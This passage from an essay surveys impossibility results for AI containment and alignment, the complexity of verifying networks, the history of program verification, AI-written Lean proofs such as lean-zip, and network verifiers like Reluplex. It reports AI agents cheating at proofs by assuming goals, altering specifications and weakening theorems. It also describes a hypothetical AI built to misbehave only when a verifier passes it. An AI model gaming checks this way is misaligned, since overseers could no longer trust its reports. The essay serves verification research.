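Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed theorems of this kind and concluded that limits on deduction, including Rice's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also found that some results have assumptions that limit their use. Yampolskiy had himself concluded that AI is uncontrollable, and they list that result as proved without full rigour and only "under degenerate conditions".

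### Containment, alignment and self-modification

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the argument to harm. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary program and, if that program halts, harms people. A procedure that recognised every harmful program would therefore solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine in every case. They set formal verification aside because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would take the state of the world as its input.

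The conclusion depends largely on the assumption that the AI will run arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers could build a very capable AI that does not. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they carry out.

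Even a machine that runs arbitrary programs need not be able to do harm with them. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues depends on this, because it requires the arbitrary program to be harmless while it runs. They ensure this by isolating the program from the outside world, a limit that holds for every program, including those nobody understands. They also accept that approximate checks can work, with an error rate that can be made as small as one likes but never zero, and they note that people use smartphones every day without a proof that opening an application won't start a nuclear war.

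Melo, Máximo and colleagues proved a similar result for alignment in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They define alignment using a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. An AI is aligned if the judge returns true for all its inputs. No verifier can decide this for every AI, because somebody could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves only if the verifier passes it. They still think people can build provably aligned machines.

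Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that rewrite themselves. He treats each rewriting step as a rule that turns one program into another, and proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the rule leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. The result holds if the rule depends only on what a program does, a program that never answers counts as unsafe and remains so, and the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status under the rule is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

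He then claims that even somebody who knows that a system is safe now cannot decide whether it will be safe after the next step. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. There, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule restricts a program so that it answers only when the input is 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now also knows that it will be unsafe after the next step. The only undecidable question is whether the program was safe to begin with.

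The claim does hold for some other rules. Suppose safety concerns only the answer to question 0, and the rule makes the program answer question 0 as it used to answer question 1. Then knowing the old answer to question 0 doesn't help. But a designer who chooses the rule can avoid such cases, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if the designer permits only a small, fixed set of changes. He adds that this restriction would make the system less able to improve itself.

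### Finite networks and the worst case

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle somebody could check one by going through all its possible states. But a memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The practical question for finite machines is therefore how fast the work of checking grows with their size.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites Katz and colleagues' 2017 finding that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would also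 yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and this open question is called P versus NP.

The logic puzzle 3-SAT helps show where the difficulty comes from. Each variable in the puzzle is 0 or 1, and each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x is 1, or y is 1, or z is 0". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. One ReLU unit can test the example clause by computing 1 − x − y − (1 − z), and it outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A final unit subtracts all these outputs from 1, so it outputs 1 only if no clause fails. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, this network can output 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly tell, for every network, whether it ever outputs 1 could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Trying all the inputs would take too long, because even 300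 variables have about 2 × 10^90 combinations of values.

Proving that a network is safe means showing that no bad input exists. This puts the problem in coNP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) states that verifying the safety of an AI's policy is coNP-complete, and calls a safety-critical AI system a logical impossibility. The complexity result does not support the second claim, because it allows for any number of systems that are easy to verify.

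Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, can be much harder to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position in a text draws information from just one other position at a time. It proves that deciding whether such a network accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Mathematicians have proved that no quick method exists for problems this hard, but they have not proved this for NP-complete problems.

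The proof uses small networks that accept only very long texts. A network can check that a text lists the four-bit numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order by comparing each number with the one before it, and the shortest text it accepts has 16 entries. A network that does this for 40-bit numbers is only moderately larger, but its shortest text has more than a trillion entries. Bergsträßer and colleagues arrange such lists in rows and have the network also compare each entry with the one in the same column of the previous row. Each row can then record the whole memory of a computer at one moment, and the network can check that each row follows correctly from the one before. Deciding whether the network accepts any text therefore requires deciding whether that computation ever succeeds. For a suitable computation, the network's size grows only as a fixed power of n, but the shortest text it accepts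 has at least 2^(2^n) rows, which is a 309-digit number when n is 10.

Nobody will ever give a chatbot a text of that length. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) covers the more realistic case in which input length is limited. For small transformers with two attention layers, proving that a certain output never occurs is then coNP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that idealised transformers that take inputs of any length can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them. Bergsträßer and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for some transformers when the precision of their numbers has no fixed limit.

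These hardness results all concern the worst case, meaning the hardest problem of each size. They rule out a method that is quick for every network, or would if P and NP differ, but a particular network may still be easy to check. For example, if every weight leading into a network's last unit is zero, the network's output never changes, so checking it takes almost no work even if it has a billion weights.

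Großmann accepts that the results describe the worst case, but argues that this is the right standard for a general guarantee, because such a guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases too. That argument is good when a regulator must apply one procedure to whatever networks companies submit. A developer is in a better position, because they can choose a network that is easy to check, and researchers have methods that verify particular networks. Model checking, in which a computer compares a design with its specification, is also hard in the worst case. The general problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, yet Yao acknowledges that engineers have used model checking successfully on hardware and software for decades.

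In October 2026 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about these problems, with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n, as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

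Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive minimum running times for many other problems, and those minimums are no longer supported. Neither is any claim that checking a ReLU network must take exponential time because 3-SAT does. NP-completeness still stands, because it only compares the difficulty of one problem with that of others, and P versus NP remains open. A method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially can still be too slow to be practical. If it took 2^√n steps for a puzzle with n variables, for instance, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take about 10^30 steps. The refutation does not affect the EXPSPACE result, or undecidability, which has nothing to do with speed.

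### What a checker can still do

CSER compares Rice's theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, although people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem. Developers only need to check the program they intend to run. A single yes-or-no question about a single program cannot be undecidable, because either a procedure that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" gets it right. But knowing which answer is right requires a proof about that program, which may be hard to find and for some programs does not exist.

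A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but it allows this kind of checker, which rejects some safe programs along with the unsafe ones. Such a checker can handle the AI that Melo and colleagues designed to defeat a verifier. That AI misbehaves only if the verifier passes it. The checker finds no proof that the AI is safe and rejects it, so the AI behaves well, but nobody gets to use a program that is in fact harmless. A checker that rejected everything would be just as safe but useless, so a good checker must also accept many of the programs people want.

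Perfect numbers provide an example. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 does (1 + 2 + 3) and 28 does (1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14). Mathematicians have searched for centuries for an odd one without finding any or proving that none exist. Consider a program that goes through the odd numbers in order, adds up the smaller divisors of each, and stops when it reaches a perfect number. If the program is required to finish, a checker that has no proof that an odd perfect number exists must reject the program.

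If a counter stops the loop after 1,000 numbers, the checker can accept the program without any number theory, once it has confirmed that each round of the loop ends and that nothing else in the program can change the counter. It can also settle other questions about the program by running it to the end. It would quickly find that the program never finds an odd perfect number, because there is none below 2,000. However, the program can no longer find an odd perfect number beyond the limit. The limit also has to be low enough to be useful, and Melo and colleagues suggest bounds of around 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000.

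They propose that designers start with a finite set of parts and ways to combine them, then prove that each part has the desired property and that each way of combining parts preserves it. Using only these parts and combinations, designers could build an unlimited number of different machines, all with the property. They also propose a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless dummy output. The filter works for any network that always finishes, whether or not anyone understands the network.

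A single pass through an ordinary network always finishes because it is a fixed amount of arithmetic, but a loop that runs the network repeatedly may never finish. A chatbot keeps writing until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so only the operator's cap on length guarantees that it stops. If a programmer puts the chatbot inside another loop, as an agent that keeps acting until its task is done, the combined system may run forever unless that loop also has a limit.

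The title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* is nevertheless too strong, because a program can finish on every input and still be impossible to check in general. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs P for n steps and prints LAUNCH if P has finished by then. It finishes for every n, but it prints LAUNCH for some n if and only if P finishes. A check that covers all inputs therefore needs a limit on the inputs as well as a guarantee that the program halts. Melo and colleagues do assume such a limit when they discuss networks. The filter doesn't need one, because it judges only the output it is given. It does need a good judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

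Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not remove the problem. He grants that somebody can check one fixed finite machine, but a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite machines. This limit matters if a system may turn itself into any of them, but not if a designer has only one machine or makes the system stop for a new check after every change. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this last arrangement, and his main complaint is that the checks may take too long.

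### Programs that people understand

These proofs hold even when people understand the program. A search for an odd perfect number takes a few lines of code, and anyone who knows what a divisor is can explain every step and still not know whether the search will end. The program that prints LAUNCH in the proof of Rice's theorem is just as easy to understand if P is.

Even very small machines can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss abstract machines with only five internal states, whose instructions fit on a postcard. One of them runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. When they wrote, people believed that about 40 others would run forever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but mathematicians found arguments that covered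 every machine of this size.

A program that nobody understands can still be checkable. A trained network that takes a fixed number of bits has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle somebody could check any exactly specified limit on its output by trying them all. Whether a problem is undecidable depends on the range of programs and inputs that a procedure must cover, not on how well people understand one machine.

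A defender of the argument about opaque machines can reply that people find proofs about a program by understanding it, so they can't find proofs about an opaque one. That would link opacity to loss of control, but neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's is about how people find proofs. Some proofs also don't require understanding the whole program. The checker accepted the limited search because of its counter, and it could have done so even if each round of the loop had been a fixed amount of arithmetic that nobody could explain.

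## Proofs about programs that nobody has read

The counter that limited the search for an odd perfect number made it easy to prove that the search would end. Formal verification proves things about much larger programs by using similar facts, which stay true however the program runs. For decades people wrote these proofs by hand, which took enormous effort. AI systems now write many of them, and often the programs too, so a program can come with a proof that it meets its specification even though no person has read the program or the proof.

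### How a proof can cover every input

The following program divides a whole number a by a whole number b, using only subtraction. When it finishes, q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

If a is 17 and b is 5, r goes from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, and q counts the three subtractions. That run tests one pair of numbers. To cover every pair, a programmer first writes a precondition, which must be true before the program starts. Here, a must be at least 0 and b at least 1. The postcondition, which must be true when the program stops, is that a = q × b + r, with r at least 0 and less than b. Together, they are the program's specification.

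The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program checks whether to repeat the loop. A suitable invariant here is that a = q × b + r and r is at least 0. It is true at the start, when q is 0 and r is a. Each round keeps the equation true, because adding 1 to q adds b to q × b, and the same round subtracts b from r. Each round also keeps r at least 0, because the program subtracts b only when r is at least b. When the loop stops, r is less than b, which together with the invariant gives the postcondition. The loop always stops, because r falls by at least 1 in each round and cannot fall below 0.

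This reasoning does not depend on the values of a and b or on the number of rounds. If the invariant is true before one round, it is true before the next, so it is still true after three trillion rounds.

If b is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever. The precondition excludes that case, so the proof is still correct, but somebody else has to make sure that b is never 0. The proof also treats a and b as ordinary whole numbers, whereas the numbers in a computer have a largest value, after which they usually start again from zero. That causes no error here, because neither q nor r ever exceeds a.

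The same proof would work if each round also did some arithmetic that nobody could explain, as long as that arithmetic always finished and could not change a, b, q or r.

The method is nearly as old as the computer. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits Turing and John von Neumann with using it on small programs, long before Robert Floyd described it in general form in 1967. It is simple to apply to a five-line program. In a large program, thousands of these arguments have to fit together, with the postcondition of one part supplying the precondition of the next.

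### Trusting a proof without following it

In a formal proof, each step applies one of a short list of rules to statements that earlier steps established. A proof checker is a program that rejects a proof if any step breaks the rules. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as it is easier to confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 than to find those two factors. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proof checking, since the checker never has to find a proof.

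Anyone who trusts the checker can therefore trust the theorem without following the proof. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) explains that once the theorem is stated correctly, all that matters, at least in theory, is that a proof exists. This makes proofs a suitable task for AI systems, even though they often produce plausible nonsense. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that nonsense does little harm in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

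The checker could also have faults. Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the kernel, the part users must trust, should be a few thousand lines long so that people can audit all of it. In June 2026, Lean's developers listed several independent kernels, written in different languages, and noted that disagreements between them expose faults that a single kernel would miss. McCarthy had considered the objection that verifying the verifier leads to an infinite regress. He answered that the verifier is a single program, so it deserves a great deal of human checking if many people use it.

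In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved but about which he still had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to Lean's developers, the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

A person who skips the proof still has to examine the specification, including the definitions of all its terms. They also have to trust the kernel and the rest of the trusted base, which includes the software and hardware that run the program.

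### The critics of 1979 and 1988

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was "bound to fail". They thought that a proof persuades mathematicians only because other mathematicians read it, restate it, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work. Errors can survive even this scrutiny. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Mathematicians corrected such errors, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs were too long, shallow and dull for a community ever to form around them, and wrote of such a proof that "nobody is ever going to read it".

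De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the program was formally correct, but not how reliable or safe it was, or what it would do outside its limits. They thought trusting the message would be dangerous, because designers who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards. They also predicted that a verifier would never produce this message for a real program.

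De Millo and colleagues also had objections to specifications. A program starts out as an informal wish, so the step from that wish to a formal specification cannot be formal. Real specifications are long and peculiar (the payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 rates of pay), and they change constantly. They saw no reason to think that a proof about one program would carry over to another that differed by a single line.

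The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a different objection in *Program Verification*. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. He argued that people can prove things about algorithms but can learn about programs only from experience, so a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

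Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article ill-informed and dangerous, and denied that verification aimed at an absolute guarantee for a program running on a physical machine. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had aimed at just such a guarantee. Fetzer conceded that a weaker kind of verification can apply to physical machines, but said that it is never conclusive.

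Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gave what seems the best answer. The proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and its conclusion holds for the real computer to the extent that the model fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and Barwise thought that models of computers fit better than most. He quoted Hoare as writing in 1969 that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment", which made Hoare's claim conditional. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a model of them.

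Fetzer was right that no proof can rule out a broken chip. McCarthy replied that machines do sometimes fail, but programmers would be much better off if this were the usual reason their programs went wrong. Fetzer's argument is a good reason to state the trusted base, but it doesn't justify skipping the proof.

The objection about reading has held up worst. De Millo and colleagues considered an automatic verifier, but thought that people could have only blind faith in it. They did not consider that people might examine a small checker very closely and then use it to check all the long proofs. An early success of this approach was the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had proved incorrectly. Georges Gonthier completed a proof of it in 2005 in the proof language Rocq, then called Coq. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof is about 60,000 lines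 long. Nobody has found a way round the informal step to a specification, so that point still stands.

Leslie Lamport, who had answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that it made excellent observations but came to some wrong conclusions. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) describes an event where De Millo, Lipton and the moderator all agreed that the 1979 paper had survived the test of time.

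### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

Real programs did eventually earn the word "VERIFIED". In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof about seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and keeps other programs apart. Kleppmann gives its size as 8,700 lines of the programming language C. The proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code. De Millo and colleagues had imagined about 67, so if anything they overestimated the length, but they were right about the effort. ImperialViolet cites the team's finding that the proof took about 10 times as long as designing and writing the kernel. Klein (2017), of the seL4 team, wrote that automated methods were still not powerful enough to discover deep and large proofs by themselves.

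The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct, so a fault in any of these could still make seL4 misbehave. In 2018, for example, researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which extract secrets from ordinary processors through side effects. The usual mathematical description of a processor omits these side effects, so a proof based on it cannot rule the attacks out.

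A compiler translates a program from a language like C into the instructions a processor carries out. If it translates wrongly, a proof about the C version doesn't guarantee what the processor will do. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the work at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

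Researchers later tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that Xuejun Yang and colleagues presented in 2011. Csmith writes random C programs, which researchers compile with several compilers to see whether the results agree. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, 2026) reports that Csmith found no faults in the parts of CompCert that the proof covered, but found some in the front end, which the proof did not cover. The faults in the front end make the clean result for the rest much better evidence, because a clean result alone might only have meant that the tests were too easy.

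### lean-zip, a library that an AI wrote and proved

zlib is a compression library written in C, and a great many programs contain it. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with very little human guidance. The result is called lean-zip. Claude had no special training in proving theorems. As de Moura describes the work, the AI first wrote a readable version of the library, which passed zlib's existing tests. The AI then stated and proved theorems about it. When de Moura wrote, work was still going on to produce a faster version and prove that it always gives the same results as the readable one.

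The main theorem is that when any data smaller than a gigabyte is compressed, at any compression level, the decompressor will return exactly the original data without reporting an error. The number of possible inputs has more than two and a half billion digits, so testing could never cover more than a negligible fraction of them.

The one-gigabyte limit comes from a fixed allowance of steps that the AI had used, much like the counter on the search for perfect numbers, and not from compression itself. The AI chose a size for which it could prove that the allowance was enough. De Moura thought that a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. By June 2026, Lean's developers were showing a version of the theorem in which users choose their own limit.

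The theorem guarantees less than it seems to. A compressor that returned its input unchanged, with a decompressor that did the same, would satisfy it. So the theorem does not guarantee that the compressed data are smaller or that other programs can read them. Users depend mostly on the tests for those properties. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, but attackers are more likely to send a file that no correct compressor would produce.

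A programmer tested this in April 2026 and described the results on To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! He removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that the AI agent testing it, another Claude, would not learn that the code had been proved correct and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totalling 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 files by hand imitating known attacks on zlib. It found no memory faults in the verified code.

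It did find two faults elsewhere. Both involve lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and which no theorem covered. The parser tries to allocate as much memory as the header specifies, without first checking that size against the actual size of the file. If the header gives a size of several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and crashes.

The second fault is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To allocate n bytes for a program, the runtime reserves n + 24. The largest number it can handle is 2^64 − 1, and adding 24 to that wraps around past zero to 23. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes, and when the program reads a file into them, the data overwrite whatever lies beyond. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to cause this. The proof about division did not need to account for wrap-around because its numbers never grew, but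 nobody had shown anything similar about the runtime. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 until then, and a repair was pending when the post appeared.

Lean itself partly explains the clean result. It makes programmers prove that a position in a list exists or handle the case where it doesn't, which prevents many memory faults even in code with no other theorems. The unverified parser crashed, but its own Lean code did not corrupt memory either. The 105 million runs are therefore stronger evidence for the language than for the round-trip theorem, although such evidence is hardly necessary for the theorem if the kernel is sound.

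The C library, zlib, has fared worse. The version 1.4 release notes on zlib's page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* (2026), list several memory faults that its developers fixed in November 2026. In every release from 1.2.8 to 1.3.2, one function could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte space. The comparison isn't quite fair, because zlib does more than lean-zip and many more people have attacked it. Still, years of expert attention and very wide use had not removed these faults.

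### What coding agents can prove, and how they cheat

Other people got similar results in 2026. The programmer behind ImperialViolet wrote a simple decoder in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Zstandard's official description gives three sample tables for testing the procedure that builds the decoder's tables. Several AI models proved that every table the procedure can produce has the right size, gives each symbol its proper share of the entries, and never leads the decoder to an entry that doesn't exist. They also proved that, for any symbol and any next entry, exactly one of the symbol's entries leads there. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the allowance on a $20 monthly subscription, though the models had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about.

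Larger proofs show the same change. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that an AI agent took about four days to write a 7,800-line proof about one stage of a compiler. A comparable proof had taken the human author several months. The author wrote none of the new proof but had to explain the reasoning in a few places where the agent got stuck. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, De Moura (2026) reports that ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 theorems, and that he neither wrote nor edited any of it.

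An agent can also write the specification. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies an existing program, decides what ought to be true of it, and tries to prove it in Lean with almost no human work. On three real programs it produced more than 1,200 theorems, and it found faults in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems means little, because an agent can prove any number of trivial ones. The faults are better evidence that some of the specifications were useful. De Millo and colleagues had warned that a proof is valuable only if the program and its specification have independent origins. Lean Squad comes closer to meeting that condition than a system in which the same agents write both, because those agents may build the same misunderstanding into each.

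The most careful account of the difficulties is Spiwack's *Are we formal proofs yet?* (September 2026). Spiwack, who has a doctorate in formal proof, tried writing only the specifications for a small program that solves logic puzzles like 3-SAT, and left nearly all the code and all the proofs to an AI agent. He was impressed by the proofs, and by how well the agent repaired them after a change to the program. The repairs partly answer De Millo and colleagues, who thought constant changes would make verification hopeless. But the main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack got it wrong at first. He estimated very roughly that the proofs cost a hundred times as much to generate as the code, and thought he would have finished sooner by writing the program by hand without any proofs.

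The agent also cheated. It assumed statements it was supposed to prove, and it altered the specification. Once it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* likewise warns that models may silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

Some of these tricks are easier to catch than others. Proof languages such as Lean and Rocq can list everything a theorem assumes, so a missing proof shows up automatically. A weakened specification doesn't, because the agent has given a valid proof of a different statement. A person has to notice the change, and Spiwack found such changes easy to miss among thousands of lines of new proof. He recommends keeping the important statements separate so that any change stands out. He had lost track of the proofs long before the end, and one file was more than 7,000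 lines long. This made the work harder to manage but the theorems no less certain.

### What this does to the argument

Formal verification can give assurance about situations that nobody has tested, so the fourth premise of the argument about opaque machines, that only testing can give such assurance, is false as a general statement. The first premise, that nobody can exclude a behaviour without knowing what in the machine would produce it, is also doubtful. People who use lean-zip can be sure that a round trip will not lose their data, within the size limit and given the trusted base, without knowing which mistakes in the code would have caused a loss.

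The knowledge is in the proof, and anybody with enough patience could read it. The program, lean-zip, is not opaque in the strict sense either, because it is ordinary code with loops and named parts. It shows that a person can rely on a constraint without understanding the program, but not whether anyone can prove something equally useful about a trained network, which has no such parts.

The trusted base is the more manageable of the remaining problems. The fault in Lean's runtime affected every Lean program that stores data in the same way, but one repair fixes them all. Proofs like the one for CompCert can also gradually reduce how much of the base people simply assume is correct.

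Specifications are harder to improve, especially for programs that act on the world. McCarthy's example was a program that tells pilots when to land. Its specification could be that it never clears a plane to land until the previous one has reported leaving the runway. This concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, so a proof can settle it. Another specification could be that the planes land safely. That also depends on whether the sensors work, whether the pilots obey and whether some other plane is ignoring the system, and proving it would require a mathematical theory of all of these. Barwise thought that such theories were the weakest part of the whole enterprise, and wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with predicting what users will do.

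## Proofs about trained networks

Nobody can say what most of a trained network's weights do, but the arithmetic in each unit is simple enough for a computer to calculate bounds on the network's output for a given range of inputs.

### Bounding a network by hand

Here is a network with one input x, two ReLU units A and B, and one output y:

```
A = max(0, x)
B = max(0, 1 - x)
y = A + B
```

Suppose x can be any number from −2 to 3, and the specification is that y never exceeds 5. Nobody can test every input, because there are infinitely many.

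The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network, one layer at a time. Unit A receives a number between −2 and 3 and replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output is between 0 and 3. Unit B receives 1 − x, which is also between −2 and 3, so its output has the same range. The next layer adds the two outputs, so y is between 0 and 6. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the specification.

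The bound is loose because A reaches 3 only when x is 3, and B reaches 3 only when x is −2. The method does not account for both units depending on the same x, so it allows for both extremes at once, even though y never exceeds 3.

Splitting unit A into two cases recovers some of the lost information. If x is 0 or less, A is 0 and B is between 1 and 3, so y is at most 3. If x is 0 or more, A is at most 3 and B is at most 1, so y is at most 4. One of the two cases must apply, so y never exceeds 4, which proves the specification. Splitting B as well would lower the bound to 3.

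Checking a network with n units can require up to 2^n cases. Tools usually need far fewer, because the bounds already show whether many of the units are on or off. For example, when x is 0 or less, B receives at least 1, so it must be on and doesn't need to be split.

A tool can also avoid splits by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of just two numbers. For x between −2 and 3, the line 0.6x + 1.2 is never below A, and the line 1.8 − 0.6x is never below B. Their sum is 3 because the x terms cancel, so y is at most 3. The terms rarely cancel so completely in deep networks, but the lines still preserve some of the dependence on x that intervals lose.

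### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied case splitting to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers were considering replacing the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier tools had handled networks with about 20 hidden units. The inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

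Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property. It starts with provisional values for all the units and repairs any that break the network's rules. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. If it checks every case and finds no violation, the property holds.

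Two of the properties were that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved both for all 42 networks they tested, in about eight hours for one property and three and a half for the other. Proving a harder property, about distant, slower aircraft, took more than four and a half days for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

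Reluplex also found a fault in one network. If the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice had been a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex produced an input for which the network did neither. There had already been signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

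Another result shows that a network can violate its specification without being faulty. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated this requirement. The networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice, and on reflection the violations were acceptable.

The proofs also rely on software that is assumed to be correct. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results. The properties they checked concern only the network's advice, and they left to future work the question of whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision.

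### What the tools can prove now

Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools on 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with case splitting, won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

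Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 2026, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Many took only a few seconds, though computers have also improved since 2017. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47, and Katz and colleagues had already judged at least 35 of those failures acceptable.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each of its 18 problems was to determine whether small changes to a particular picture could change the network's answer. Some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole picture. α,β-CROWN proved that the answer would stay the same in all 18.

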